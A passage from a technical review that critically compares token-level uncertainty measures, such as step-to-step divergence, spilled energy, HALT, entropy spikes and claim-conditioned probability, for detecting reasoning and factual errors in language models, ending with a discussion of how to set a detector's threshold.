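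That does not show that early instability is corrective, in the sense that the model makes a mistake and then fixes it. An answer often opens with a free choice of wording, such as whether to restate the problem, and entropy can be high there for reasons unrelated to the arithmetic. An early peak may therefore mean only that the calculation went smoothly and produced no higher peak later.

Chen and colleagues also give a theorem that late corrections succeed with at most some small probability. It adds little, because it assumes that a model which gets onto the correct path with too few steps left will finish correctly with at most that probability.

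Problem difficulty could explain part of the pattern, since a hard problem may produce both late uncertainty and a wrong answer. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a large effect of this kind for spontaneous changes of course in written reasoning, rather than in probabilities. At a sampling temperature of zero, traces from a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that changed course were correct 20% of the time, 45 percentage points less often than the others. A regression that adjusted for the problem and the stage of training reduced the difference to under 7 points. A similar adjustment might shrink the gap between early and late peaks.

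Diffusion language models show a loosely similar pattern. On GSM8K, *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (2025) found that wrong answers typically kept changing until the last fifth of the iterations. The parallel is limited because those models repeatedly revise the same positions.

Chen and colleagues also pooled 900 runs of the Llama model and measured the gap between the log-probabilities of the two leading candidates at the peak, and how much it had narrowed since the previous step. It narrowed by 1.82 on average in correct answers and by 1.05 in wrong ones. They interpret the larger drop as a decisive revision. Just before the peak, the leading candidate was typically about eight times as probable as the second in correct answers and about four and a half times as probable in wrong ones. Confidence therefore fell more sharply at the peak in correct answers, which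 does not fit the idea that a sharp change is a sign of error.

### The reversal on ReClor

Chen and colleagues ran the one-billion-parameter Llama model on 300 questions from ReClor, a multiple-choice dataset on logical reasoning. The AUROC was 0.054, which means that when a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher instability score about 95% of the time. Taken at face value, high instability would strongly predict a correct answer on this dataset, the reverse of the expected relationship.

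However, the model's accuracy was only 2.7%, so the AUROC rests on about 8 correct answers out of 300. ReClor questions have four options, so blind guessing would get about 75 right. This gap suggests that the marking missed many correct answers, perhaps because it checked only the first line of a short response. Chen and colleagues attribute the reversal to errors the model makes while its next-token distributions stay stable, which a later section discusses. Alternatively, the few responses marked correct may have had an unusual form, and the signal may have responded to that form. Eight answers are too few to decide between these explanations, or to establish that instability is associated with correct answers in logical reasoning.

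### Small samples and unfinished answers

The ablation and the shuffling test use the same 300 arithmetic problems and the same small model. Chen and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 0.553 to 0.756 for the AUROC of the combined signal, and 0.545 to 0.769 for the version limited to 50 steps. The full GSM8K set is large enough to narrow the interval to roughly 0.03 either side, so the main result is well above chance. The claim that entropy accounts for nearly all of the signal's predictive power is less secure. Both tests and the definition of JSD support it, but the tests need repeating on the other five models.

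The accuracy figures also make it unclear what counted as an error. The one-billion-parameter Llama model got 12% of the 300 problems right, but 38% of the 100 in the timing experiment and 43% of the full test set of 1,319. The 300 problems are the first 300 in the full set, so with the same setup, the model would have to get more than half of the rest right. Something other than the choice of problems must have differed.

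One candidate is the default limit of 128 new tokens that Chen and colleagues set for each answer, which may be too few for a model that writes out its working. An answer cut off before the model reaches its final result is likely to be marked wrong, even if the reasoning has no errors. A detector could therefore score well just by picking out long answers. The limit may also explain why the largest Qwen model scored 50% on GSM8K, well below the 71% of a Llama model less than half its size.

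*Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* found that 36.0% of its reference solutions to hard problems were cut short at a token budget close to the one in the original study. A larger budget reduced the rate to 3.2%, and the correlation under study moved further from zero. Truncation can therefore hide a relationship as well as create one. The reproduction's main recommendation is to report the truncation rate, because it can't be determined from an entropy statistic.

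The largest model in these experiments has eight billion parameters, so they say little about how the signal behaves in current frontier systems.

### Tests closer to factual error

As of October 2026, no one appears to have replicated Chen and colleagues' results or tested token-to-token JSD on factual questions that a model must answer from memory. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) measures divergence on factual prompts, but it compares a correct run with a false run of the same prompt rather than successive steps of one run.

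Freja, Catak and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of successive divergence in *EvalQReason*, but they compared reasoning steps instead of tokens. They prompted the model to number its steps, averaged the full-vocabulary next-token distributions within each step, and measured the divergence between the averages for successive steps. A step usually contains many tokens, so averaging smooths out much of the change that comes from moving one position along in a sentence. They also reran any answer that lacked a final result with a higher limit, up to 2,048 tokens, which reduces the problem of unfinished answers.

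Freja and colleagues turned these divergences into about 20 features per answer, such as the average, the trend and the largest jump, and trained classifiers to predict whether the answer was correct. The features draw on KL divergence, JSD, two other measures of distance, and changes in entropy. With two seven-billion-parameter models, the AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.82 on 500 competition mathematics problems. On MedQA, a set of 1,243 multiple-choice questions from medical board examinations, it was between 0.58 and 0.63.

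Of these datasets, MedQA comes closest to testing factual recall, because it depends heavily on medical knowledge and supplies no reference passage. The divergence curves for its right and wrong answers were nearly identical. A wrong diagnosis can come from faulty reasoning as well as from a missing fact, so comparing MedQA with mathematics does not fully separate the two kinds of error. Still, even trained classifiers using several measures had an AUROC close to chance, so divergence alone would probably do no better.

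In mathematics, Freja and colleagues got better results from neural networks that read the whole sequence of divergences than from simpler classifiers. One network reached an AUROC of 1.00 on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, but this is weak evidence because the model being tested had solved only 33 of the problems and the test set held only some of those. The simpler classifiers' AUROC on the same examination ranged from 0.40 to 0.82. The networks also did somewhat better than the simpler classifiers on MedQA, but still separated right answers from wrong ones only weakly.

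*HALT* tests a related measure on factual errors. One of its baselines tracks how evenly probability is split between the chosen token and the most likely alternative, and scores a text by the change in that split from token to token. This score had an AUROC of 0.509, close to chance, on FAVA, a collection of annotated responses to knowledge-intensive queries. Its AUROC was 0.657 on RAGTruth, which concerns faithfulness to a source document. Simple scores based on entropy or text probability also stayed between 0.46 and 0.54 on FAVA, so measures of change are not the only ones that fail there.

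The test is indirect, because HALT ran existing responses through an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to obtain the probabilities. These probabilities measure how predictable the text was to that model, but the model that originally wrote a false statement may have been more or less certain of it.

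## Other measures that compare neighbouring steps

Step-to-step JSD compares two complete distributions, so it mostly reflects the move to a new position in the text. *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models* (Minut, Dewidar and Masi, 2026) instead compares two numbers, one from the current step and one from the next, which should be equal by the chain rule of probability. The difference, called spilled energy, predicts errors on factual questions well above chance. But nothing in training makes the two numbers match, and it is unclear whether using the second step improves the prediction.

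### How to compute spilled energy

An energy-based model assigns each possible object an energy E and makes its probability proportional to exp(−E), so low energy means high probability. The softmax function has this form if a token's energy is minus its logit. Let z_t(v) be the logit of token v at step t, let x_t be the token the model writes, and let L_t be the logarithm of the softmax denominator:

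L_t = ln Σ_v exp(z_t(v))

The log-probability of the written token is then z_t(x_t) − L_t. The argument for spilled energy has four steps:

1. By the chain rule, the probability of x_t given the earlier text equals the probability of the text up to and including x_t, divided by the probability of the text before x_t.
2. The softmax is also a fraction, with exp(z_t(x_t)) on top and exp(L_t) below. Minut and colleagues equate the two numerators and the two denominators.
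3. At the next step, the text up to and including x_t has become the earlier text, so its probability is now in the denominator, exp(L_(t+1)).
4. Both z_t(x_t) and L_(t+1) therefore represent the same probability and should be equal.

Spilled energy is the amount by which they differ:

ΔE_t = L_(t+1) − z_t(x_t)

The paper's definition contains two versions of this formula with opposite signs. The version here fits the paper's arithmetic experiment, in which wrong answers score higher.

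In the toy example from the first section, the logits after "The capital of Australia is" were 4 for "Canberra", 2 for "Sydney" and 1 for "Melbourne". Suppose the next step has logits of 4 for a full stop, 2 for a comma and 0 for "and", whichever city the model writes.

| | Model writes "Canberra" | Model writes "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of the written token | 4 | 2 |
| L at the next step | 4.14 | 4.14 |
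| Spilled energy | 0.14 | 2.14 |
| Negative log-probability | 0.17 | 2.17 |

The last two rows are nearly the same because the two quantities are closely related. Substituting the log-probability into the definition gives

ΔE_t = −ln p_t(x_t) + (L_(t+1) − L_t)

Only the term in brackets compares neighbouring steps. That term is −0.03 for both cities, so the whole gap between "Canberra" and "Sydney" comes from the probability of the written token.

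### Should the two quantities match?

Adding 3 to every logit at the step after "Canberra" would leave the next-token probabilities unchanged, because the softmax cancels the constant. But it would raise the spilled energy of "Canberra" from 0.14 to 3.14, above the 2.14 for "Sydney", so the right answer would look more suspicious than the wrong one.

Step 2 is the weak point in the argument, because two equal fractions can have different numerators, as 1/2 and 2/4 do. The probabilities fix the difference between z_t(x_t) and L_t, but not the level of either. Minut and colleagues prove that the numerator and denominator energies within a single generation step share a normalizing constant, but this does not tie the level of one step to the level of the next.

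Training does not force the two quantities to agree either. The usual loss is the negative log-probability of the correct next token, and adding a constant to all the logits of a step leaves it unchanged. Minut and colleagues acknowledge that neither the loss nor the architecture forces agreement, and they think a detector can exploit the mismatch.

For them to agree everywhere, L would have to fall at each step by the negative log-probability of the token just written. In a 100-token text averaging 0.5 nats per token, L would have to fall by 50 nats in total. If L stays at roughly the same level, its changes cancel over a long text, and the average spilled energy is close to the average negative log-probability. A training penalty that held L at zero would remove the arbitrary constant, but spilled energy would then equal the negative log-probability, which can be computed from a single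 step.

Agreement would not guarantee truth anyway. A model could satisfy the chain rule perfectly and still give a false sentence a high probability.

The level of the logits might carry information about errors, though training does not constrain it. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Semantic Energy* that probabilities computed after the softmax fail to capture a model's inherent uncertainty, so they build their detector on logits. If they are right, spilled energy could work for reasons that have little to do with the chain rule.

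### Results on nine benchmarks

Minut and colleagues first tested spilled energy on sums of 13-digit numbers. They made wrong answers by adding a random offset to the correct one, ranging from 1 to 10 in the hardest condition. Spilled energy separated right from wrong answers in every condition and did better than plain logits, especially for small offsets. The test is easy in one respect, because the experimenters inserted the wrong digits and the model had probably given them low probabilities, whereas a model's own mistakes are tokens it generated itself.

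The main experiment covers nine benchmarks and counts any error as a hallucination. In their conference slides, Minut and colleagues list factual mistakes, biased outputs, failures of common sense and unverifiable claims together. The table gives the average AUROC over the benchmarks.

| Model | Spilled energy (min) | Marginalized energy (max) | Marginalized energy (min) | Logit (max) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
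| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.732 | 0.657 | 0.629 | 0.546 | 0.642 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.687 | 0.594 | 0.577 | 0.569 | 0.628 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.775 | 0.537 | 0.711 | 0.634 | 0.656 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.739 | 0.746 | 0.772 | 0.495 | 0.621 |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 0.759 | 0.733 | 0.630 | 0.558 | – |
| Gemma 3 1B Instruct | 0.687 | 0.728 | 0.496 | 0.566 | – |

Marginalized energy is −L at a single step. The probe column averages nine small classifiers, each trained on the model's internal activations for one benchmark. Most of them are therefore applied to a task they were not trained on. Another baseline, which uses the model's own judgment of whether its answer is true, averaged between 0.51 and 0.56 on the Llama and Mistral models.

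The averages don't show how much the results differed between kinds of error. On TriviaQA's factual questions, spilled energy had an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.92 across the six models. On Winogrande, which tests common sense through ambiguous pronouns, it was between 0.48 and 0.55. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, it reached 0.9997 with the base Llama model. Such a near-perfect result is more likely to reflect the format of the answers than an ability to detect errors. For example, if nearly all of a model's wrong answers used the same label, a score that only distinguished the labels would look like an excellent error detector.

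The TriviaQA figures are much better than any in the previous section, but they depend on knowing where the answer is in the response. For open-ended questions, a separate Mistral model extracts the short answer from the full response, and the score covers only those tokens. Minut and colleagues discard a response if extraction still fails after five retries. The extraction success rate with the instruction-tuned Mistral ranged from 87% to 94% on the six datasets they list.

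Locating the answer raised the average AUROC of spilled energy by 24%, to 0.733. The score without this step was 0.49, or about chance, if the 24% means percentage points, and 0.59 if it means a relative increase. Plain logits gained only 9%. Locating the answer helps spilled energy because the measure also rises at punctuation marks and at the first words of sentences, where many continuations are plausible even in a correct answer.

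An answer can span several tokens, so its score is either the minimum or the maximum over them. This choice also seems to reverse whether a high or a low score counts as suspicious. IMDB asks whether a film review is positive or negative, and a one-token answer has the same minimum and maximum. Yet with the instruction-tuned Llama, marginalized energy had an AUROC of 0.856 with the maximum and 0.144 with the minimum. These add up to 1, as they would if the same scores were read in opposite directions. The same happens with the other Llama and Mistral models. The method needs no trained classifier, but choosing the better option for a new model still requires some labelled answers.

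That reversal also allows a test of whether the level of the logits is consistently related to errors. On MNLI, marginalized energy with the maximum had AUROCs of 0.899 for the instruction-tuned Llama, 0.109 for the base Llama, 0.176 for the instruction-tuned Mistral and 0.960 for the base Mistral. So the level can be informative, but in opposite directions for closely related models, as one might expect of a quantity that training doesn't constrain.

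Even so, marginalized energy beats spilled energy on average for the base Mistral and the smaller Gemma. Minut and colleagues describe both measures as new for language models, but *D²HScore* (2025), which presents another hallucination detector, had already used the single-step measure as a baseline. It averaged the measure over the answer and used a temperature of 0.7.

Spilled energy compares less favourably with plain logits when the logit baseline uses the minimum instead of the maximum, which is used throughout the main results. An appendix gives the minimum for the base Llama model, where it raises the logit's average AUROC from 0.569 to 0.726, above the 0.687 for spilled energy. The logit also does better on TriviaQA, at 0.845 against 0.785. Because the logit comes from a single step, comparing neighbouring steps made the detector worse on average for this model. The paper doesn't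 report the minimum of the logit for the other models.

It also has no baseline that uses the token's log-probability. Spilled energy is the negative log-probability plus the change in L, so that baseline is needed to show whether the second step adds anything. Until someone runs it, the good results on factual questions are evidence that token-level scores can detect factual errors once the answer has been located, but only weak evidence that comparing steps helps.

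### HALT and the order of the steps

Instead of using a fixed formula, *HALT* trains a neural network on the whole sequence of log-probabilities. At each step the network receives 25 numbers. Twenty are the log-probabilities of the written token and the leading alternatives. The other five are:

- the average of those 20 log-probabilities
- the rank of the written token
- the entropy of the list
- the entropy of the list without the written token
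- the change since the previous step in how evenly probability is split between the written token and its strongest rival

The network is a bidirectional GRU with about five million parameters. It is a recurrent network that reads the sequence forwards and backwards, keeping a running summary in each direction. It averages the largest 15% of its per-step outputs and turns the average into a probability that the response contains a hallucination.

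The training data contains about 60,000 labelled responses from chat, question answering, summarization and descriptions of structured data. The test set has 8,114 responses in ten categories, five of them about reasoning, so it mixes factual, reasoning and faithfulness errors. The main measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and clean responses. Each F1 score combines the share of responses given a label that are labelled correctly with the share of responses in that class that are found.

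With log-probabilities from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, HALT scored 0.670, compared with 0.507 for random guessing in proportion to the classes. A text classifier with about 30 times as many parameters as HALT, trained on the same responses, scored 0.619, so the log-probabilities seem to contain information that the wording does not. Response length alone had an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.72 for HALT, so length does not explain the result well.

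Results on factual errors are weaker or less certain. HALT scored 0.769 on the "World Knowledge" category, but only 36 of the category's 182 test responses are clean. On FAVA, its AUROC was 0.613. On answers that the Llama model generated itself, HALT's AUROC was 0.65 for HotpotQA and 0.66 for Movies, a set of film questions. Spilled energy scored 0.860 and 0.893 on datasets of the same names with a slightly older Llama, but it had an advantage because another model located the answer first. HALT's best result, 0.90, was on SQuAD, where the answer is in a supplied passage.

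To justify using the sequence, HALT compares sequence models with simpler classifiers that use only summary statistics for each response. The better of the simpler classifiers scored 0.430, while the sequence models scored between 0.551 and 0.670. HALT attributes this gap to temporal structure, meaning how uncertainty develops over the response.

However, the summary statistics discard more than the order. Averaging one very uncertain step with one very certain step gives the same result as averaging two moderate ones, and a sequence model can distinguish these cases without using the order. A fairer control would be to shuffle the steps and retrain the network, or to use a network that processes each step separately before pooling. HALT includes neither control, so the gap of 12 to 24 points is an upper estimate of what order contributes.

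Reading the sequence in both directions rather than only forwards raised the score from 0.600 to 0.670, which suggests that the context around a step helps. But a bidirectional network has to wait for the complete response, which is a drawback for live monitoring. Adding the step-change feature to the other inputs raised the score only from 0.660 to 0.670. This small gain doesn't show how useful changes are, because a recurrent network can work them out from neighbouring inputs.

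The step-change baseline from the previous section was near chance on FAVA, but this is little evidence of whether large swings within a response predict factual errors. HALT averages the signed changes over the response, so the intermediate values cancel, leaving the last value minus the first, divided by the number of changes. A response with large swings in the middle would therefore score the same as a steady one of the same length with the same first and last values.

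The trained network is also specific to the model that supplied the log-probabilities. The detector trained on Llama scored 0.670 on Llama's log-probabilities but 0.540 on Qwen's, not far above random guessing. Training a new detector takes only minutes on one GPU. Separate detectors for eight models, ranging from 360 million to 70 billion parameters, scored between 0.593 and 0.670.

### Entropy spikes in masked diffusion models

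Masked diffusion models largely avoid the problem of comparing different positions, because successive iterations revise predictions for the same positions. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models of this kind in *Rethinking in Spikes*. The models answer questions about images, so their errors include claims that the image doesn't support, which are closer to faithfulness errors than to false statements about the world.

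At each iteration, the method averages the entropy over the positions that are still masked. This average normally falls as the model fills in more of the text. An iteration counts as a spike if the change in average entropy exceeds the mean of recent changes by more than one standard deviation. The window of recent changes covers 16 iterations in the experiments, because shorter windows produced unstable triggers and longer ones mixed different stages of generation.

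About 80% of hallucinated tokens fell in spike regions in the two models analysed, LLaDA-V and Dream-VL. The paper describes spikes as rare, but its main text doesn't give the share of correct tokens that fell in spike regions, so the false-alarm rate can't be calculated. If the changes followed a normal distribution, about 16% of iterations would count as spikes by chance. Compared with that, 80% would be a strong concentration, but if 10% of all tokens were hallucinated and 16% of all tokens fell in spike regions, half of the tokens in those regions would still be correct.

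The comparison is also imperfect because the set of masked positions shrinks. If one masked position has an entropy of 0.1 and four others have an entropy of 1, the average is 0.82. When the model fills in the most certain position and nothing else changes, the average rises to 1. This effect is small while many positions remain masked, which is when most spikes occur. The first half of the process contained 71% of the spikes in LLaDA-V and 62% in Dream-VL.

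Two further experiments support the idea that spikes mark unreliable moments. The models normally fix the positions where they are most confident. When Xu and colleagues made LLaDA-V choose positions at random in 10% of iterations, performance dropped clearly on three datasets, but choosing at random during spikes made almost no difference. Confidence therefore seems to be a poor guide to which position to fix during a spike.

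They then had the model, at each spike, feed its probability-weighted candidates back in as input before fixing any token, and repeat this until the KL divergence between successive predictions for the same positions was small. This raised LLaDA-V's accuracy on POPE, a test of whether models report objects that are not in an image, from 89.6% to 91.5%. The procedure also worked better when triggered at spikes than at regular intervals, so the timing of the spikes carries some information. The extra passes replaced later iterations, so the gain did not come from more computation.

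These results do not carry over directly to models that write from left to right, where successive entropies belong to different positions. In Chen and colleagues' arithmetic test, the largest change in entropy predicted these models' errors only weakly. Comparing each change with those in a recent window could still be useful, but the tokens in that window would have different grammatical roles. A closer counterpart to the diffusion experiment would keep the question fixed, for example by recomputing the probability of each candidate answer as the text grows. That would require extra runs of the model, which would remove much of the computational saving that makes step-to-step measures attractive.

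## Which tokens of a false statement carry the signal

Spilled energy worked much better once another model had located the answer within the response, because some tokens in a false statement carry much more signal than others. Uncertainty tends to be highest at the token where the false content starts and can return to normal by the next token.

### The first token and the rest

The main evidence comes from *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) and concerns faithfulness errors. Snel and Oh used responses from RAGTruth, in which human annotators had marked unsupported text. They took logits from three Llama 2 chat models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral, running each model on the responses it had originally written. This avoids a weakness of the HALT experiments, which often took probabilities from a model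 that had not written the text.

Each model's responses contain about 1,400 to 2,000 unsupported spans, with a median length of six to eight tokens. Snel and Oh grouped the tokens in these spans by their position within the span, then measured how well various signals separated each group from the unmarked tokens. The signals included entropy, perplexity, the probability and logit of the written token, and summaries of the full set of logits, such as its mean and variance.

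Entropy and perplexity had AUROCs close to 0.8 for first tokens with all four models, but every signal was only slightly better than chance for later tokens.

Because of this difference, a detector that scores near chance over all unsupported tokens may still be fairly good at finding where an unsupported span starts. For example, if a seven-token span has an AUROC of 0.8 for its first token and 0.52 for each of the other six, the AUROC over all seven is the average, 0.56.

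The figure of 0.8 probably overstates how well entropy separates false from true content, because the unmarked tokens include commas, articles and word endings, which usually have low entropy. A fairer comparison would be with the first tokens of supported names and dates, where new content also begins. Snel and Oh checked whether unmarked tokens show a similar pattern by position, but they counted from the start of the response, not from the start of a name or claim. They also found that the AUROC for first tokens varied widely between responses.

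### Why the uncertainty fades

Suppose a model does not know where a composer was born and falsely writes "Thessaloniki", in four tokens. The numbers here are invented.

| Token | Probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Th | 0.12 | 2.6 |
| ess | 0.90 | 0.4 |
| alon | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| iki | 0.99 | 0.1 |

Many cities are possible at the first token of the composer's birthplace, but few start with "Th", and after "Thess" there is only one likely candidate. From then on the model is completing a spelling, so its high confidence is justified. The high probability of "iki" after "Thessalon" gives no information about where the composer was born. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) makes the general point that every token can be highly likely given the text before it while the claim as a whole is false.

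The effect can extend beyond the name. If the model then writes that the composer grew up speaking Greek, that may also be false, but it can have a high probability because it follows naturally from the birthplace. A false date may be different, because the day, month and year are separate choices and the probability can be spread over several values for each.

Step-to-step JSD, by contrast, stays close to its maximum throughout the name, whether the name is true or false, because the model expects "ess" at one step and "alon" at the next. Only the entropy term in Chen and colleagues' instability signal would show where the false content began.

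### The same prompt with different outcomes

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* studies how errors start by having a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model complete each of 61 prompts 20 times at a temperature of 0.7. The prompts included factual questions, sentences with a false premise, and prompts about invented people and events. For 27 of the prompts, at least two completions were right and at least two were wrong. For example, three completions of "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" correctly named Naypyidaw, while the other 17 were wrong, typically naming Yangon.

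For each of these mixed prompts, the paper takes six correct runs and six incorrect ones. At each step, it averages the next-token distributions within each group and computes the KL divergence between the two averages. This divergence compares different runs at the same step, not successive steps of one run.

At step 0, where the model chooses its first token, the KL divergence is zero because the prompt is the same. At step 1 it ranges from 0.12 to 19.25 and exceeds 0.5 in 23 of the 25 prompts analysed. In the other two, both arithmetic, it first exceeds 0.5 at step 2. The paper concludes that the model commits to a right or wrong answer abruptly, at its first token, rather than gradually.

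Much of this jump would occur even without an error. A model that has written the start of "Naypyidaw" must continue with different letters than one that has written the start of "Yangon", so the distributions would differ sharply even if both names were correct. Comparing correct runs that start with different words would show how much of the divergence is due to error, but the paper doesn't make this comparison. It does acknowledge that it measures the consequences of the fork rather than the fork itself.

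The paper also ranks prompt types by their divergence at step 1, with factual prompts highest. That ranking is doubtful because it counts 6 factual prompts and 19 about invented things, although only 4 of the factual prompts and 8 of those about invented things had mixed outcomes.

In this design, the right and wrong runs share a single distribution when the model chooses its first token, so a detector that measures entropy or divergence from an earlier step gets the same value for both. Only the probability of the chosen token can differ, and for Myanmar it is probably higher for the wrong answer, which was nearly six times as common. High entropy at this step can show that the model is at risk of answering a question wrongly, but not whether a particular answer is wrong.

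The paper then tested whether a run heading toward a right or wrong answer can be switched to the other. It replaced the internal state at one layer with the state from a run of the same prompt that had the opposite outcome. At the most effective layer for each direction, a single replacement turned 87.5% of right runs wrong but only 33.3% of wrong runs right. If wrong runs are this hard to correct, the corrective instability that Chen and colleagues describe in arithmetic should be rare in factual answers.

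But each percentage rests on 24 trials, and the results are noisy. Three of the experiments include the same correction, at layer 20 and step 1, and it succeeded in 20.8%, 29.2% and 12.5% of trials. The asymmetry is also hard to interpret. When the model answered these prompts again without intervention, it was right only 10.4% of the time, so it may tend to get them wrong anyway. The paper has no matching baseline for how often a right run would turn wrong without intervention.

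### Uncertainty about wording

Entropy also rises where the uncertainty isn't about a fact, such as at the start of a clause or at a choice between synonyms. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) compares the answers "The capital of France is Paris" and "It's Paris", which state the same fact but get different token-level scores because the wording differs. In a similar example from *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a small Qwen model spread its probability over many phrasings when answering an opinion question, although its sampled answers all took the same position.

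An influential attempt to remove this noise is claim-conditioned probability (CCP), which Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, introduced. They argue that a model writing a biography can be uncertain about three things at any step:

- which claim to make next, such as a year of graduation or a field of study
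- which words to use, such as "art" or "painting"
- what the claim should say, such as whether the field was painting, acting or sculpture

Only uncertainty about what the claim should say bears on whether it is true. CCP tries to isolate it as follows:

1. Take the ten most probable words at a position, including the one the model wrote.
2. Substitute each of them for the written word, keeping the earlier part of the claim.
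3. Use a small natural language inference (NLI) model to classify whether each new version entails the original, contradicts it or does neither.
4. Divide the probability of the entailing words by the probability of the entailing and contradicting words together.

Suppose that after "She trained as a" a model gives "doctor" a probability of 0.40, "physician" 0.20, "lawyer" 0.15 and "young" 0.25, and writes "doctor". The entropy is 1.32 nats, which suggests uncertainty. CCP counts "physician" together with "doctor" because they mean the same thing, and excludes "young" because it would begin a different claim. CCP is therefore (0.40 + 0.20) / (0.40 + 0.20 + 0.15), or 0.80.

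The uncertainty of a claim is one minus the product of its words' claim-conditioned probabilities (CCPs), where function words such as "the" have a CCP of 1. Low-uncertainty tokens later in a false name have CCPs near 1, so they barely change the product, and the claim's score still reflects the uncertainty at the start of the name.

Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on biographies of famous people, so the errors are factual. An automatic checker labelled each claim by comparing it with Wikipedia. Across four models writing in English, CCP had AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.71, compared with 0.54 to 0.64 for the best of the other methods. On 100 claims that people checked, CCP scored 0.78 and the highest token entropy in the claim scored 0.69. The automatic labels matched the human ones only 77.2% of the time, which may explain part of the gap between the two sets of results.

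CCP can filter out irrelevant uncertainty, but it can't add uncertainty that the model lacks. If the model puts nearly all the probability on one false city, the contradicting alternatives have almost no weight and CCP is close to 1. A later section covers errors that the model assigns high probability from their first token.

### Successors to claim-conditioned probability

CCP remained a common baseline in 2025 and 2026. It reached an AUROC of 0.772 on *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual benchmark of claims. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), it ranked claims in long answers better than the other claim-level scores for every model tested. It did less well in *IUQ* (2026), with AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.68. IUQ turns each claim into a question for the model. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) proposes another claim-level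 measure, designed to be fast, and includes CCP in its experiments.

Agnimo and colleagues adapted CCP to whole answers by multiplying over every position, which makes the score sensitive to length. If every position has a CCP of 0.99, the product is 0.94 for a 6-token answer but 0.14 for one of 194 tokens, the average length of their RAGTruth responses. Their version also gives the NLI model isolated tokens instead of claims. Fadeeva and colleagues found that removing this context lowered the AUROC by 0.02.

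Other methods keep the usual token scores but give more weight to the tokens that matter most to the meaning. Liang and colleagues describe TokenSAR, which uses an NLI model to judge each token's relevance, and CoT-UQ, which asks the language model to pick out keywords.

Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder to separate right answers from wrong answers to the same question. They average the token entropies, and the length of the vector that the encoder produces for each token determines that token's weight. Over 18 combinations of models and datasets, half of them with questions about images, the weighting raised the mean AUROC from 0.640 to 0.678. The gain was larger on TriviaQA's factual questions, from 0.669 to 0.769. On HotpotQA the AUROC fell from 0.738 to 0.699, which contradicts the paper's claim that the weighting "strictly improves" token-level methods.

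### Maximum, mean or answer token

A detector that scores each token still has to combine the scores. Suppose a model writes "She was born in Thessaloniki." about two composers. For the first, the city is a guess, and its four tokens have the entropies in the earlier table. For the second, the model has learned the birthplace, and each of the four tokens has an entropy of 0.1. The other tokens have the same entropies in both cases: 1.6 for "She", 2.8 for "was", 1.5 for "born", 0.8 for "in" and 1.0 for the full stop.

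| Score | Guessing, statement false | Knows, statement true |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over the sentence | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Mean over the sentence | 1.21 | 0.90 |
| Mean over the name | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| First token of the name | 2.6 | 0.1 |

The maximum over the sentence doesn't reflect the difference because the verb, where the model could have made many other claims, has the highest entropy in both cases. The mean does reflect it, but the effect shrinks as the text gets longer. In a text of 120 tokens, an extra 2.5 nats at one token raises the mean by only 0.02 nats.

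A maximum is more useful over a short span of text. In preliminary experiments, Fadeeva and colleagues found that the maximum entropy within a claim predicted factual errors noticeably better than the average or the minimum. Chen and colleagues take the maximum over a whole answer, where an irrelevant peak is more likely to set the score.

For factual errors, it therefore seems best to locate the answer and score only its tokens, as Minut and colleagues did. The first token is the natural choice, but it fails when rival answers start with the same token. For example, a model can give "New" nearly all the probability and then split the probability of the next token between "York" and "Orleans". Taking the maximum score over the answer's tokens avoids this problem. A later section compares first-token confidence with sampling.

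A detector that needs little computation is also less appealing if it must first locate the answer. Fadeeva and colleagues used GPT-4 to split the biographies into claims, and they could not match about 5% of one model's claims to the original text. Their estimate that CCP adds 3% to 8% to the running time excludes the splitting and matching. The detector must also wait until the claim is complete.

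## Choosing a threshold

A detector needs a threshold above which it flags an answer or a token. With an AUROC around 0.65, most flags will be wrong unless errors are common. The right threshold depends on the model, its settings and the subject.

### Ways to set the alarm level

The simplest option is a fixed threshold, such as flagging any answer whose instability signal exceeds 2. This needs no labelled data, but it doesn't guarantee any particular false-positive rate, because the same threshold could flag very different shares of correct answers from two models. A sampling method in a later section uses a fixed threshold of 0.5 on the variance across answers.

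Another option is a quantile of the scores on known-good text. If someone scores a set of right answers and puts the threshold at the 95th percentile, about 5% of new right answers will exceed it. With n right answers and the threshold at the k-th lowest score, the chance that a new right answer exceeds it is at most

(n + 1 − k) / (n + 1)

If the threshold is the 95th lowest score among 99 correct answers, the detector has a 5% chance of flagging a new correct answer. This holds for any distribution of scores, provided the new answer comes from the same source as the others, because it is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The 5% is an average over possible sets of 99 answers, and the true rate for a single set will usually be between 3% and 7%. Because the method uses only correct answers, it can't guarantee how many wrong ones the detector will catch. Without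 any labels, setting the threshold at a quantile of all the scores fixes the share of answers that the detector flags, which helps with planning reviewers' work but doesn't control false alarms.

With both right and wrong answers, it is possible to draw the ROC curve, which plots the share of wrong answers caught against the false-alarm rate for every threshold. Choosing a point on the curve requires a view on costs. If a share π of answers is wrong, a miss costs c_m and a false alarm costs c_f, the expected cost per answer is

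π · c_m · (1 − share caught) + (1 − π) · c_f · (false-alarm rate)

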